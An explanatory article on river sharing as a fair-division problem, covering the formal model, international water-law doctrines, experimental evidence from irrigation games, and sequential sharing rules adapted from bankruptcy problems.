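# River sharing: dividing a resource among agents who take it in a fixed order

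## The river model and the ideas it needs

River sharing is a problem in game theory and the theory of fair division. Several users, which may be countries, provinces, cities or farms, sit in a line along a river. Water enters at several points and flows one way, so whatever one user keeps is lost to everyone downstream. The problem is to decide how much each user may keep, and whether a user who lets water pass should get something in return. According to Kilgour and Dinar's 1995 World Bank working paper, *Are stable agreements for sharing international river waters now possible*, international river and lake basins cover about 47 percent of the world's continental land. Meshel (2020) notes in *Swimming Against the Current* that fewer than half of the surface waters that cross borders are covered by any agreement.

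Suppose three farms share a small river. Each summer 6 units of water enter at the top farm, 1 at the middle farm and 5 at the bottom farm. An equal split of these 12 units would give each farm 4, but this is impossible because the top two farms would need 8 units between them and only 7 enter at or above the middle farm. The other 5 enter downstream and can't flow back up. Within that limit, the top farm could keep all 6 of its units or let them all flow past, and the physical facts don't determine which it ought to do.

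### Agents, inflows and rules

The model numbers the users, or agents, from 1 (furthest upstream) to n (furthest downstream). The inflow e_i is the water that enters at agent i's location, and x_i is the amount agent i receives. A division is feasible if, for every k from 1 to n,

x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_k ≤ e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_k.

The first k agents together can never receive more than the water that entered at their locations. For the three farms this means x_1 ≤ 6, x_1 + x_2 ≤ 7 and x_1 + x_2 + x_3 ≤ 12. The equal split satisfies the first and last inequalities but violates the second, so checking the total is not enough. The condition limits what upstream agents can get, but it would let the bottom farm have all 12 units.

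The model can describe what an agent wants with either a claim or a benefit function. A claim, c_i, is the amount of water agent i asks for. A benefit function, b_i(x), carries more information because it gives the value in money of every amount x that agent i might receive. Economists usually assume that benefit functions are concave, so that an extra unit is never worth more than the one before it. A claim is roughly what is left of a benefit function when the rest is unknown. *Independence Axioms for Water Allocation* (van den Brink, Estévez-Fernández and colleagues, 2011) treats a claim as the special case of a benefit function in which each unit is worth 1 up to c_i and further units are worth nothing.

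A rule is a formula that gives a division for every possible river problem, not just for one river in one year. An axiom is a property that one might require of a fair rule. Some axioms are hard to dispute. Scale invariance, for instance, means that if every inflow doubles, every share doubles. Other axioms imply a moral position even though they seem technical. Upstream invariance means that a change in the inflow at one location doesn't affect the shares of everyone above it, so a drought at the bottom of the river never obliges anyone at the top to give up water.

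The basic model has a single channel, though some later models have several springs or a delta. It covers rivers that run from one agent's land into the next, which lawyers call successive, but not rivers that form the border between two countries. (The Rio Grande, discussed below, does both.) It also ignores water that seeps back into the river after irrigation, so any unit an agent keeps is lost to agents downstream.

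### Water, rights and welfare

Dividing a river can mean dividing any of three things, and a good rule for one may make no sense for another.

The simplest thing to divide is the water itself. A division then lists how much each agent may use, and the natural data are inflows and claims. No agent should get more than it claims, so if the claims are small, some water may run on to the sea.

Courts and treaty conferences more often divide rights to water than the water itself. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2026), in *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers*, model this case with rules that use only the inflows, leaving out claims and benefits. They require a division to be feasible and non-wasteful, so that the rights add up to the whole inflow. This suits rights better than water, because a right is still worth having in a year when its holder doesn't need it. Since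 the rules leave out claims and benefits, a country cannot enlarge its share by exaggerating its needs, but its real needs are ignored too.

The remaining possibility is to divide welfare, which requires that agents can pay each other. Suppose a unit of water is worth 1 to the top farm, which grows hay, and 5 to the bottom farm, which grows tomatoes. If the top farm lets the unit flow past and the bottom farm pays 3 for it, each is better off by 2. In the model, agent i's welfare is b_i(x_i) + t_i, where t_i is the money it receives, or pays if t_i is negative. The t_i cannot sum to more than zero, since no outsider puts money in. An outcome is efficient if the allocation of water maximizes the sum of benefits and the t_i sum to exactly zero.

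With money payments, the problem has two parts: dividing the water and deciding who pays whom. In *Sharing a River*, Ambec and Sprumont (2002) assume that every benefit function is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so each extra unit of water adds some benefit but less than the one before. Exactly one division of the water is then efficient. Only the payments remain to be settled, and they can produce any distribution of the total benefit. But adding up benefits in money counts a dollar the same for every agent, so the efficient division gives the water to whoever gets the most money from it, and only the payments can protect a poor agent. Where agents cannot or will not pay one another, the benefits can be distributed only through the division of the water.

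Van den Brink and colleagues give a practical reason for taking payments seriously. International rivers usually have few parties and formal water markets are scarce, so trade normally happens by contract, and the contract sets both the water to deliver and the payment for it.

### The legal doctrines

A rule for sharing the water has to start from a view of who owns it. The economists took these views from international law, where states have argued over ownership since the nineteenth century.

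Absolute territorial sovereignty is the doctrine that an agent may use all the water entering on its own territory, regardless of the effect downstream. It is also called the Harmon doctrine, after a dispute over the Rio Grande, which rises in Colorado and reaches the Mexican border near El Paso. In the late nineteenth century, farmers in Colorado and New Mexico diverted more and more of the river, and the Mexican towns around Ciudad Juárez ran short of water. Mexico protested in October 1895 that its people had used the water for hundreds of years before anyone in Colorado did. The State Department asked the Attorney General, Judson Harmon, for an opinion, and he replied that December that international law imposed "no liability or obligation upon the United States". His opinion drew mainly on an 1812 Supreme Court case about the immunity of a foreign ship.

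The United States then settled. In a 1906 treaty, it agreed to deliver 60,000 acre-feet a year (about 74 million cubic metres) to Mexico, which gave up its claims for past losses. McCaffrey (2019), in *The Theoretical Bases of International Watercourse Law*, concludes that the United States never adopted Harmon's position in this dispute or any later one. He also concludes that other governments that made similar claims, including India and Austria, eventually signed agreements that shared the water or recognised their neighbours' interests.

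The United States, however, wrote into the 1906 treaty that it conceded no legal basis for Mexico's claims, according to McCaffrey (1986), *Second report on the law of the non-navigational uses of international watercourses*, prepared for the UN's International Law Commission. The same report cites the lawyer C. B. Bourne, who doubted in 1965 whether Washington had really dropped the doctrine, because its counsel had still relied on it in proceedings with Canada in 1950 and 1951. The treaty is therefore good evidence of what an upstream state will do under pressure from a neighbour, but weaker evidence of what it thinks it owes. A state's position on a river also affects its arguments. When Canada planned to divert the Columbia River, the United States was downstream and argued from prior use, much as Mexico had.

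The opposite doctrine, unlimited territorial integrity, entitles an agent to the full natural flow from upstream. Lawyers, including McCaffrey, usually write "absolute" where economists write "unlimited". The doctrine in effect gives downstream states a veto, and it is hardest on upstream countries that develop late. Egypt came close to claiming this right in 1981, when it denied that any country may take measures that affect a river's flow in another, although it had earlier agreed to the Owen Falls Dam in Uganda. In the Lake Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain, the tribunal found no general rule of law that a state must get its neighbour's consent before using the water power of a shared river.

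Limited territorial sovereignty lies between these. A state may use the water on its territory as long as it does not cause significant harm to others, and every state on the river has an equal right to use the water. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration likewise combines a sovereign right to exploit one's own resources with a responsibility not to damage the environment of other states. McCaffrey considers limited territorial sovereignty the prevailing theory today.

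The last principle, which economists call territorial integration of all basin states, is that the basin belongs to all its states together, no matter where the water enters. The closest legal idea is the "community of interest", which the Permanent Court of International Justice applied to navigation on the Oder in 1929 and the International Court of Justice extended to other uses in 1997. It is a weaker idea. On McCaffrey's reading, it gives states a shared interest in the river and a reason to manage it jointly, but not co-ownership or a veto.

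International water law now rests on two principles: equitable and reasonable utilisation, which gives each state a fair share of the river's uses, and the duty to cause no significant harm. In 1966, the commentary to the International Law Association's *Helsinki Rules* already noted that virtually all states that had spoken on the Harmon doctrine had rejected it. According to the UN Watercourses Convention's *Theories of allocation*, a guide to the 1997 treaty, equitable utilisation is now customary law, which binds states without a treaty. In its 1997 judgment on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had infringed Hungary's right to an equitable share by taking 80 to 90 percent of the water.

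Neither principle specifies quantities, and lawyers disagree about how the two fit together. Meshel calls their relation unsettled and argues, against the more common view, that the duty to avoid significant harm should take priority. In the dispute over Ethiopia's dam on the Blue Nile, for example, Ethiopia appeals to its equitable share and Egypt to its protection from harm. The law rules out the two extremes but allows a wide range of divisions between them, and the formal rules are proposals for choosing within that range.

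### From doctrine to formula

Authors differ in how they turn a doctrine into mathematics. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero treat absolute territorial sovereignty as a rule that gives each farm a right to its own inflow, so the three farms with inflows of 6, 1 and 5 have rights to (6, 1, 5). This departs slightly from Harmon, who was concerned with all the water inside a country's borders, including water that arrived from upstream. If the top farm uses 4 of its 6 units, Harmon's view would let the middle farm take the remaining 2 as well as its own 1, whereas the formal rule gives it a right to only 1.

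Unlimited territorial integrity is harder to define. Van den Brink and colleagues read it, in its extreme form, as entitling each agent to all the water that enters at or above its location. The farms can then claim 6, 7 and 12 units, a total of 25, from a river that holds 12. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero instead base their reading on the duty not to alter the flow. The top and middle farms must then pass on all the water that reaches them, so the allocation is (0, 0, 12). Their geometric rules, in which each agent keeps a fixed fraction of the water reaching it and passes on the rest, lie between keeping all the water and passing it all on, and represent limited territorial sovereignty.

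Joint ownership by the whole basin suggests an equal split to many people, but for these farms that would be (4, 4, 4), which is infeasible. Either the shares have to be adjusted to what the river allows, or money has to make up the difference.

Ambec and Sprumont use the doctrines as limits on welfare. Sovereignty requires that every group of agents get at least the welfare it could secure from its own inflows, and integrity requires that no group get more than it could reach if nobody upstream used any water. Only the downstream incremental solution satisfies both requirements. It gives each agent the welfare it adds to the best joint result of the agents above it.

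### Where the model came from

Kilgour and Dinar set up a simple formal model of how the states of a river basin divide its water when the flow varies. They observed that river agreements often last only until the first drought, when there is no longer enough water to give every state its full share. They asked when an agreement could enforce itself in both wet and dry years, and they proposed allocations that adjust to the flow.

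Ambec and Sprumont brought in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can gain by binding agreements and how they might share the gain. Much of the later literature builds on their paper. Ambec and Ehlers (2006), in *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries*, allowed for agents who can have enough water. This complicates the problem because an agent in the middle may then let water through to someone further down. The term "river sharing problem" has partly narrowed over time. The survey *The River Sharing Problem* defines it as the fair distribution of the welfare that comes from the best allocation of water, so a paper that uses the term may not address how to divide the water itself.

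River sharing differs from two older standard problems in fair division, so their answers may not carry over. One is dividing a cake that nobody owns beforehand, and the other is dividing a bankrupt estate among creditors whose claims exceed its assets. In both, any agent can in principle receive any amount. On a river, the resource starts out spread among the agents, so a division already exists, and some agents will compare every proposal with it. Water also flows only one way, which makes some divisions impossible. Finally, the order of the agents is fixed. A real insolvency has senior creditors, but a legislature gave them priority and could change it, whereas no legislature can change the order of countries along a river, such as Ethiopia and Egypt on the Nile.

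### Two examples

Two invented rivers serve for most of the calculations. They are small enough to work through by hand.

In the claims example, four agents have inflows (80, 10, 10, 10) and claims (50, 10, 20, 90). The river carries 110 units and the claims total 170, so the agents must go short by 60 units in total. Agent 1's inflow exceeds its claim by 30 units, while agent 4 has an inflow of 10 and a claim of 90.

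Any division of the 110 units that gives no agent more than its claim is physically possible, because the running totals of the claims of agents 1 to 3 (50, 60 and 80) are below the running totals of the inflows (80, 90 and 100). An arbitrator could therefore treat the river exactly like a bankrupt estate. Rules differ on whether agent 1, whose inflow more than covers its claim, should share in the shortage. Sequential sharing rules, for example, go down the river and at each agent divide the water present between that agent and everyone below it.

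The money example has three agents, and all 169 units enter at agent 1, so the inflows are (169, 0, 0). The benefit functions are

b_1(x) = 3√x, b_2(x) = 4√x, b_3(x) = 12√x.

Any given amount of water is worth four times as much to agent 3 as to agent 1. Each agent's benefit rises more slowly as it gets more water. For agent 3, the first unit is worth 12, and the next three together add only another 12. The benefit never stops rising, though, so every agent always wants more. An allocation is feasible if the total is at most 169. The legal doctrines are as far apart here as they can be, since agents 2 and 3 own no water under absolute territorial sovereignty, while agent 3 can demand all of it under unlimited territorial integrity.

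## Working out what happens when each agent takes its turn

Without an agreement, an upstream agent has no reason to leave water that it could use itself. The outcome is then easy to compute. Start at the top, let agent 1 take what it wants of the water at its location, add the rest to agent 2's inflow, and carry on in the same way down to agent n. The water present at agent i is

E_i = e_i + (e_1 − x_1) + ... + (e_{i−1} − x_{i−1}),

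and agent i takes the smaller of E_i and its claim c_i. If the problem has benefit functions instead of claims, the agent takes water up to its satiation point, the amount beyond which more water does it no good. An agent whose benefit never stops rising takes everything that reaches it.

This prediction does not require any agent to guess what the others will do, because each agent's best choice depends only on the water at its own location, and nothing that happens downstream can change that amount. But the prediction assumes that agents care only about their own water, and that downstream agents have nothing to offer or withhold. Neither assumption always holds when real people play the game.

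### The claims example

With inflows (80, 10, 10, 10) and claims (50, 10, 20, 90), the calculation runs as follows.

| Agent | Inflow | Water present | Claim | Takes | Passes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 0 |

The outcome is (50, 10, 20, 30). Agent 4 bears the whole shortage of 60 units, while the other three get all they asked for.

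The inflows and claims come from *Sequential Sharing Rules for River Sharing Problems* (2009), where Ansink and Weikard object that this priority strongly favours upstream agents. Small changes to the example show this. If agent 2 raises its claim from 10 to 30, the extra 20 units come entirely out of agent 4's share, which falls to 10. If agent 1's inflow drops from 80 to 50 in a dry year, agent 1 still takes 50, and agents 3 and 4 end up with 10 each. The last agent can also gain, though. If 30 units enter at agent 2 instead of 10, all of the extra 20 reaches agent 4.

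Taking in turn is closely related to absolute territorial sovereignty, because each agent ends up with its own inflow once the surplus that nobody upstream could use counts as inflow of the agents below. When an agent's inflow exceeds its satiation point, Ambec and Ehlers credit the excess to the next agent's inflow, which leaves the efficient plan unchanged. If we treat the claims as satiation points and do this all the way down the river, the inflows (80, 10, 10, 10) become (50, 10, 20, 30), which is the outcome of taking in turn.

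If a unit of water is worth 1 to any agent up to its claim, taking water in turn gives a total benefit of 110 here, and no other division could raise it. The outcome is therefore efficient, though agent 4 can complain that it is unfair.

### The money example

In the money example, agent 1 always wants more water, so it takes all 169 units and gets a benefit of 3 × 13 = 39. Agents 2 and 3 get nothing, so the total is also 39. The last unit agent 1 uses adds only about 0.12 to its benefit, whereas the first unit to reach agent 3 would be worth 12.

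If agent 1 were satiated at 25 units, agent 2 would take the remaining 144. The total benefit would rise to 15 + 48 = 63, but agent 3 would still get no water. Paying agent 1 to use less would not help agent 3 either, because agent 2 would take whatever agent 1 let past.

### Finding the efficient plan

We can find the efficient plan, the one with the largest total benefit, by comparing the agents' marginal benefits, meaning the value to each agent of a little more water. If a downstream agent has a higher marginal benefit than an agent above it, letting some of the upstream agent's water flow down raises the total. Water can always flow downstream, so in an efficient plan no agent has a higher marginal benefit than an upstream agent that takes any water.

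For a benefit function a√x, the marginal benefit is a/(2√x). The three agents have equal marginal benefits when √x is proportional to 3, 4 and 12, so x is proportional to 9, 16 and 144. These numbers add up to 169, the amount of water available, so the efficient plan is (9, 16, 144), and one more unit would be worth about 1/2 to any of the three. The benefits are also 9, 16 and 144, for a total of 169. Taking water in turn produces a total benefit of 39, so it loses 130, more than three quarters of what the river could yield. The payments determine how the agents divide that 130.

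Equal marginal benefits are not always possible, because water cannot flow upstream. For example, with inflows of (25, 0, 576) and the same benefit functions, the best division of the 601 units would give about 32 to agent 1 and 57 to agent 2 if water could flow in both directions. But only 25 units enter at or above agent 2, so the best feasible division gives 9 units to agent 1, 16 to agent 2 and 576 to agent 3. The marginal benefit is then 1/2 for agents 1 and 2 but only 1/4 for agent 3, so moving some of agent 3's water upstream would raise the total benefit.

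Ambec and Ehlers state the general condition that an efficient plan splits the river into consecutive blocks of agents. All agents in a block have the same marginal benefit, which falls from each block to the next one downstream. Every block except the last uses exactly the water that enters within it, because passing any downstream would give it to agents with a lower marginal benefit. Any agent that has reached its satiation point belongs to the last block, because its marginal benefit is zero and no later block could have a lower one.

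This gives a way to find the blocks by hand. For each k, we pool the water that enters at the first k agents and divide it so that their marginal benefits are equal. The first block ends at the k where this common marginal benefit is highest. We then repeat this from the next agent. For inflows of (25, 0, 576), the common marginal benefit is 0.30 for agent 1 alone, 0.50 for agents 1 and 2, and about 0.27 for all three, so the first block is agents 1 and 2. For inflows of (169, 0, 0), the values are 0.12, 0.19 and 0.50, so all three agents form one block.

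Van den Brink and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that benefits are concave but not necessarily strictly concave. Several efficient plans can therefore tie for the highest total, as they do in the claims example.

The condition can fail without concavity, for example when a crop needs a minimum amount of water. *Environmental variability and collective action* (Anderies, Janssen and colleagues, 2012) describes a laboratory irrigation game with such a crop. A farm earns nothing below 150 cubic feet of water, 15 tokens at 300 and a maximum of 20 at 500. With 1,500 cubic feet for five farms, an equal split earns 75 tokens in total. Taking in turn gives the farms 500, 500, 430, 70 and 0 cubic feet, which earns 59. In a severe drought, however, equal sharing can be worse than no agreement. If only 600 cubic feet arrive, an equal split gives each farm 120 cubic feet and earns nothing, while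 taking in turn lets the top farm earn 20 tokens. Giving 300 cubic feet to each of two farms would earn 30.

### What people do when they take in turn

The most direct test comes from Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015), in *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction*. They recruited 320 people, most of whom worked in agriculture, in Campo Alegre, a dry rice-growing area of south-west Colombia. They assigned each person at random to a group of five and to a place on an imaginary canal, from A at the top to E at the bottom. In each of 12 rounds, 20, 60 or 100 units of water entered at the top, and the players took what they wanted in order. Every unit was worth 100 pesos to whoever took it. The players could not talk and did not know who else was in their group, so a selfish player at A would take everything in every round.

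Player A took all the water about 20 percent of the time, and seven of the 64 people in that position did so in all 12 rounds. On average, players A to D each took more than half of the water that reached them, but well under the roughly 80 percent that people typically keep in dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say.

Leaving a fraction at each step still leaves little for the last person. Even if each player had left exactly half, E would have received about 6 units out of 100. E actually found the canal empty in 56 percent of the rounds with 100 units, at the start of a session, and in 88 percent of the rounds with 20 units, at the end. Earnings ranged from 6,000 pesos, the value of the rain that every player received, to 78,000, and averaged about 20,300, roughly a day's wage. One player E walked out of a session, upset at how the others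 had treated them.

Pfaff and colleagues also varied the order of good and bad years. Some groups started with 20 units and ended with 100, and others did the reverse. When the canal held 100 units, players in position A took a share about 14 percentage points larger if they had started with 20 units, though this result is only weakly significant. For players B to D, the difference was 18 points and the evidence was stronger. People who have left little for others may come to care less about them, but the experiment could not test this explanation. Players also took a larger fraction when those upstream had taken more. If real rivers work the same way, just after a drought is a bad time to start negotiating.

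People from the area's one community-run irrigation district, which is also the first on the real river, took about 18 points less than others when they played A. There were only 15 of them in the sample, and they were more likely than the others to own land, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

The real river at Campo Alegre has official quotas for about 1,300 users, who report needing 13,216 litres per second in total. The agency in charge allots 8,356. But most users ignored the quotas, and the agency had verified withdrawals only twice since they began. Where nobody checks, assuming that users take water in turn may predict what happens better than the quotas do. Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) write that farmers near the top of irrigation networks today face the same temptation to take more than their share, because they get water earlier or more easily.

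Upstream users were more generous in a Tanzanian experiment by D'Exelle and colleagues, which Pfaff and colleagues summarise. They most often split the water equally with downstream users, even though a production threshold made equal sharing inefficient. Unlike the Colombian players, the downstream users could respond with messages or punishment. Scarcity raised the average amount that upstream users took, and the poorest participants were the most likely to respond to it selfishly.

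### Does the order matter by itself?

On a canal, the first user has both an earlier turn and physical control of the water. Budescu, Suleiman and Rapoport (1995), in *Positional order and group size effects in resource dilemmas with uncertain resources*, separated the two by having players request points from a common pool in a fixed order without seeing earlier requests. If the requests added up to more than the pool, everyone got nothing. Standard game theory treats this as if the players moved simultaneously, so position should make no difference.

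*Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (Rapoport, 1997) describes one of these experiments, in which 45 students at the University of Haifa played in groups of five. Each student played 30 trials and changed position from trial to trial. The pool was either exactly 500 points or an uncertain amount, between 250 and 750 or between 0 and 1,000. Rapoport compares the requests with those from an earlier experiment in which players did see what others had asked for.

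| Pool | Players knew | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | position only | 95 | 92 | 88 | 81 | 85 |
| 500 | position and earlier requests | 157 | 137 | 114 | 89 | 71 |
| 250 to 750 | position only | 139 | 110 | 106 | 113 | 102 |
| 250 to 750 | position and earlier requests | 154 | 98 | 113 | 108 | 111 |
| 0 to 1,000 | position only | 182 | 164 | 154 | 117 | 121 |
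| 0 to 1,000 | position and earlier requests | 205 | 170 | 150 | 115 | 125 |

Early players asked for more even when nobody could see their requests. The trend was statistically significant for both uncertain pools, but not when everyone knew that the pool held 500. Players also guessed that those before them had asked for more. People seem to treat an early turn as a kind of entitlement, and later players seem to make room for it. The effect of position is consistent when players can see the earlier requests, as they could in *Sequential Requests from Randomly Distributed Shared Resources*.

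The first player still asked for far less than self-interest predicts. Rapoport's formula for selfish players who see the earlier requests gives first requests of 500, 375 and 500 for the three pools, but the actual averages were 157, 154 and 205. Generosity doesn't explain all of this restraint, because the last player could wipe out everyone's points by asking for too much, and some did when the others had left almost nothing. A downstream farmer can't do this. Rapoport also cites evidence from related bargaining games that people share less when they have earned their position than when the experimenter assigns it. A farmer whose family has held the top plot for generations may feel more entitled than a student who drew first place for one trial.

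### When water is worth more downstream

In the Colombian canal game a unit was worth the same to everyone, so sharing could not raise the total. Holt, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Tragedy of the common canal*, built a game closer to the money example. They ran 25 sessions of six students each at the University of Virginia. Each student had four fields, and each round the canal carried 12 units of water, enough for 12 of the 24 fields. Irrigating a field tripled its crop. The three upstream players had one good field each and the three downstream players had three each, so watering only the good fields produced the most valuable crop. Selfish upstream players would use all 12 units on their own land, which would yield about 74 percent of the maximum crop value.

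In the first three rounds, when the players could not communicate, the groups reached about 77 percent. By a rough calculation, the upstream players let about one unit in twelve pass. This result is the closest to what would happen if each player simply took in turn.

For the last three rounds, Holt and colleagues gave groups different methods to improve their results. The averages below come from their data, with five sessions for each method.

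| Rounds 4 to 6 | Average efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 77% |
| Three minutes of online chat | 87% |
| Chat and binding contracts between pairs | 88% |
| Auction of water permits | 95% |
| Fixed fee of $13 per unit | 99% |

Chat helped on average, but its effect was unpredictable. One group stayed at 77 percent, while another reached 96. Some groups agreed on loose norms, and in others the chat turned to complaints. Binding contracts, which let a downstream player pay an upstream player to use less, did no better than chat in any statistical test. The players between the two parties could take the water that the contract freed. As one player at the bottom of the canal told player 1, "the water doesn't seem to get to me anyway".

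The fee did best because $13 was more than irrigation would add on any poor field and less than it would add on any good one. But the experimenters knew the value of every field, which a real water authority would not. An auction sets a price without that knowledge but is slightly less efficient.

### When upstream users need the others

Sometimes farmers have to dig a canal and keep it clear to get water. If the downstream farmers stop helping, the upstream farmers lose water too, which gives the downstream farmers leverage they don't have in the basic river model.

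Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* with 120 villagers from six villages in Colombia and Thailand and 40 students from Bogotá and Bangkok. They played in groups of five and could not talk. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to invest in the canal. The total investment determined the amount of water, and players A to E then took water in that order, with each unit worth one token. Selfish players would invest nothing, since A would take all the water, and the group would end each round with its original 50 tokens. The most a group could earn in a round was 104 tokens.

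The groups averaged 72. Players in all five positions invested similar amounts, but A and B took much more water than D and E, and players in position E received less on average than they had invested. Janssen and colleagues compare the upstream players to "stationary bandits", who take more than their share but leave enough that the others keep producing.

The downstream players reacted to how much A took. When A took 20 percent of the water or less, the group invested an average of 22.6 tokens in the next round, compared with 17.7 when A took half or more. That difference could halve the water supply, because 16 to 20 tokens produced 20 units of water and 21 to 25 produced 40. Taking a large share could therefore hurt A in the next round.

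Surprisingly, villagers in position E, at the bottom of the canal, left 27 percent of the water that reached them, although no other player could use it. Students in the same position took everything. In interviews, some villagers explained that there are always people further down, or that the trees and birds may need the last drops.

Chat makes this kind of cooperation stronger. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Janssen and two co-authors, groups of five could talk by text before each round. Upstream players held back, downstream players responded by investing, and contributions and joint earnings rose to high levels. That study had only six groups, but Jarke-Neuert (2023), in *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*, ran a preregistered replication in Hamburg and found the same pattern with stronger statistical support. The same exchange appears with only two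 players. In *Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* (2012), the upstream player invested more and rewarded the downstream player's investment with a larger share.

Not every group reaches that outcome. Cardenas, Rodriguez and Johnson (2010) ran a similar game in Colombia and Kenya. Pfaff and colleagues report that work of this kind by Cardenas and others found that downstream users got less water and contributed less to producing it.

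After ten rounds, Janssen and colleagues let each group vote on a new rule for the next ten. The players could rotate the order, draw it at random each round, or keep the order but limit each player to 20 percent of the water. An inspector enforced the quota only when a die came up six, and then took back the excess plus a fine of 6 units. Of the 32 groups, 22 chose rotation, 7 the quota and 3 the random order.

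Rotation, the most popular rule, worked worst. Players invested more when they were about to go first, and then took most of the water, but invested less when their turn came later. Earnings in these groups fell, which pulled the average for all 160 players down from 14.4 to 13.3 tokens per round. The new rules made earnings more equal over the ten rounds, however. Under the random order, players learned their place only after investing, so they could not adjust their investment to their position. Under the quota, the other players punished cheating by investing less. The group's next investment averaged 14.8 tokens if A took half the water or more, against 26.9 when A kept to the limit. Since the groups chose their own rules, and only three chose the random order, these differences may partly reflect the kind of group that preferred each rule.

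## Dividing the water by claims

The players in the irrigation experiments could change the order of taking or cap everyone at the same share, but neither change reflects how much water each user needs. If agents can state claims, a rule can account for their needs. If they also cannot pay one another, they are in much the same position as creditors in a bankruptcy, because their claims add up to more than the available water. Ansink and Weikard adapt bankruptcy rules to rivers. Because river water enters at several places and flows only one way, they treat the river as a chain of two-sided disputes, each between one agent and everyone downstream.

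### Four rules for two claimants

Suppose two creditors claim 30 and 120 against an estate of 60. The table shows what the smaller claimant gets under each of the four classical bankruptcy rules. The larger claimant gets the rest. Here a is the smaller claim, b is the larger, and E is the estate, which is less than a + b.

| Rule | Share of the smaller claimant | Division of the 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
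| Proportional | aE/(a + b) | 12 and 48 |
| Constrained equal awards | a or E/2, whichever is smaller | 30 and 30 |
| Constrained equal losses | (E + a − b)/2, or 0 if that is negative | 0 and 60 |
| Talmud | E/2 if E is below a; a/2 if E is between a and b; (E + a − b)/2 if E is above b | 15 and 45 |

Under the proportional rule, both creditors get the same fraction of their claims, here 40 percent. Under constrained equal awards, they get the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Under constrained equal losses, they lose the same amount, except that nobody's share falls below zero. The creditors in the example lose 90 in total, so equal losses would be 45 each. That is more than the smaller creditor claimed, so that creditor gets nothing.

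Under the Talmud rule, each claimant first gets the part that the other does not claim, and they split the rest equally. The smaller creditor claims only 30 of the 60, so the larger one first gets the other 30. The larger creditor claims everything, so the smaller one gets nothing at this step. They then split the disputed 30 equally, which gives the smaller creditor 15 and the larger one 45. The name comes from disputes in the Talmud that game theorists took up in the 1980s.

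If the claims are equal, all four rules split the estate in half. Ansink and Weikard point out that many water disputes between two parties already end in similar divisions, such as equal shares or shares proportional to population or irrigable land.

### Going down the river

The excess claim of the agents below agent i is the total of their claims minus the total water that enters at their locations:

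c_Di = (c_{i+1} − e_{i+1}) + ... + (c_n − e_n).

It measures how much water the group still needs from agent i's location. A sequential sharing rule then works as follows.

1. At agent 1, divide the inflow e_1 between agent 1, with claim c_1, and the group below, with claim c_D1. Use any of the four rules.
2. Agent 1 keeps its part and lets the rest flow down.
3. Add agent 2's inflow to the water that arrives, and divide the total between agent 2 and the group below agent 2.
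4. Carry on in the same way. Agent n keeps all the water that reaches it.

In the claims example, the inflows are (80, 10, 10, 10) and the claims are (50, 10, 20, 90). Agent 2's inflow equals its claim, agent 3 needs 10 more units than it has, and agent 4 needs 80 more, so the excess claim downstream of agent 1 is 90. Agent 1 claims 50, which brings the total claim on its 80 units to 140. The proportional rule therefore gives each side 80/140 of its claim, or about 57 percent, so agent 1 keeps 28.6 units and 51.4 flow downstream. The remaining steps are similar.

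| Agent | Water present | Own claim | Excess claim below | Fraction paid | Keeps | Passes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 0.571 | 28.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | 61.4 | 10 | 90 | 0.614 | 6.1 | 55.3 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 20 | 80 | 0.653 | 13.1 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 90 | none | 0.691 | 62.2 | 0 |

The division is (28.6, 6.1, 13.1, 62.2). Compared with taking in turn, agent 4's share rises from 30 to 62.2, and most of the increase comes from agent 1's share. Other two-claimant rules give different results. Under constrained equal awards, for example, agent 1 would keep 40.

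The procedure assumes that total claims exceed total inflows on every stretch from some agent down to the last. If the inflows on such a stretch cover its claims, it needs nothing from above, and van den Brink and colleagues treat it as a separate river. This has to be checked first, because the excess claim can otherwise hide a shortage. Suppose agent 3 lacks 10 units and agent 4 has 10 to spare. Their combined excess claim is zero, although agent 4's spare water can't flow up to agent 3.

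Van den Brink and colleagues also work out the two extreme divisions that respect the claims and need no payments. Serving the claims from the top down is the same as taking in turn and gives (50, 10, 20, 30). Serving them from the bottom up gives (0, 0, 20, 90). In any other division that uses all the water and gives no agent more than its claim, the amount flowing past each agent lies between the amounts in these two divisions. Agent 1, for instance, always passes on between 30 and 80 units. An agent's share can still fall outside the extremes. Agent 3 gets 20 in both of them but only 13.1 under the proportional rule.

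Ansink and Weikard suggest using the procedure directly in negotiations. The parties agree on one of the two-claimant rules and apply it to the agent furthest upstream, who takes its share and leaves the negotiation. The others then do the same with the next agent. Ansink and Marchiori applied sequential sharing rules to Cyprus in *Reallocating Water*.

### The two axioms behind the procedure

Ansink and Weikard derive this class of rules from two axioms.

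Under the condition "only n's excess claim matters", removing the inflow of the last agent, n, and reducing its claim by the same amount should not change anyone else's share. In the claims example, agent 4 has an inflow of 10 and a claim of 90, so the others must get the same shares as if it had no inflow and a claim of 80. Ansink and Weikard write the condition for all agents, but it can't hold for agent n itself, because the river in the example holds 10 units less without agent 4's inflow.

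Their defence is that nobody else can use the water that enters at agent n, so it should go towards agent n's claim. This is hard to dispute, but the axiom also fixes what the last agent can ask of the others afterwards. Suppose an arbitrator treats the river as one estate and gives everyone the same fraction of its claim, which is feasible in this example. The fraction is 110/170, or 64.7 percent, and agent 1 gets 32.4. Removing agent 4's inflow and reducing its claim to 80 changes the fraction to 100/160, or 62.5 percent, and agent 1 gets only 31.3. The arbitrator's rule violates the axiom because it counts agent 4's own 10 units as part of its 64.7 percent. Anyone who thinks that all agents should have the same fraction of their needs met will therefore reject the axiom.

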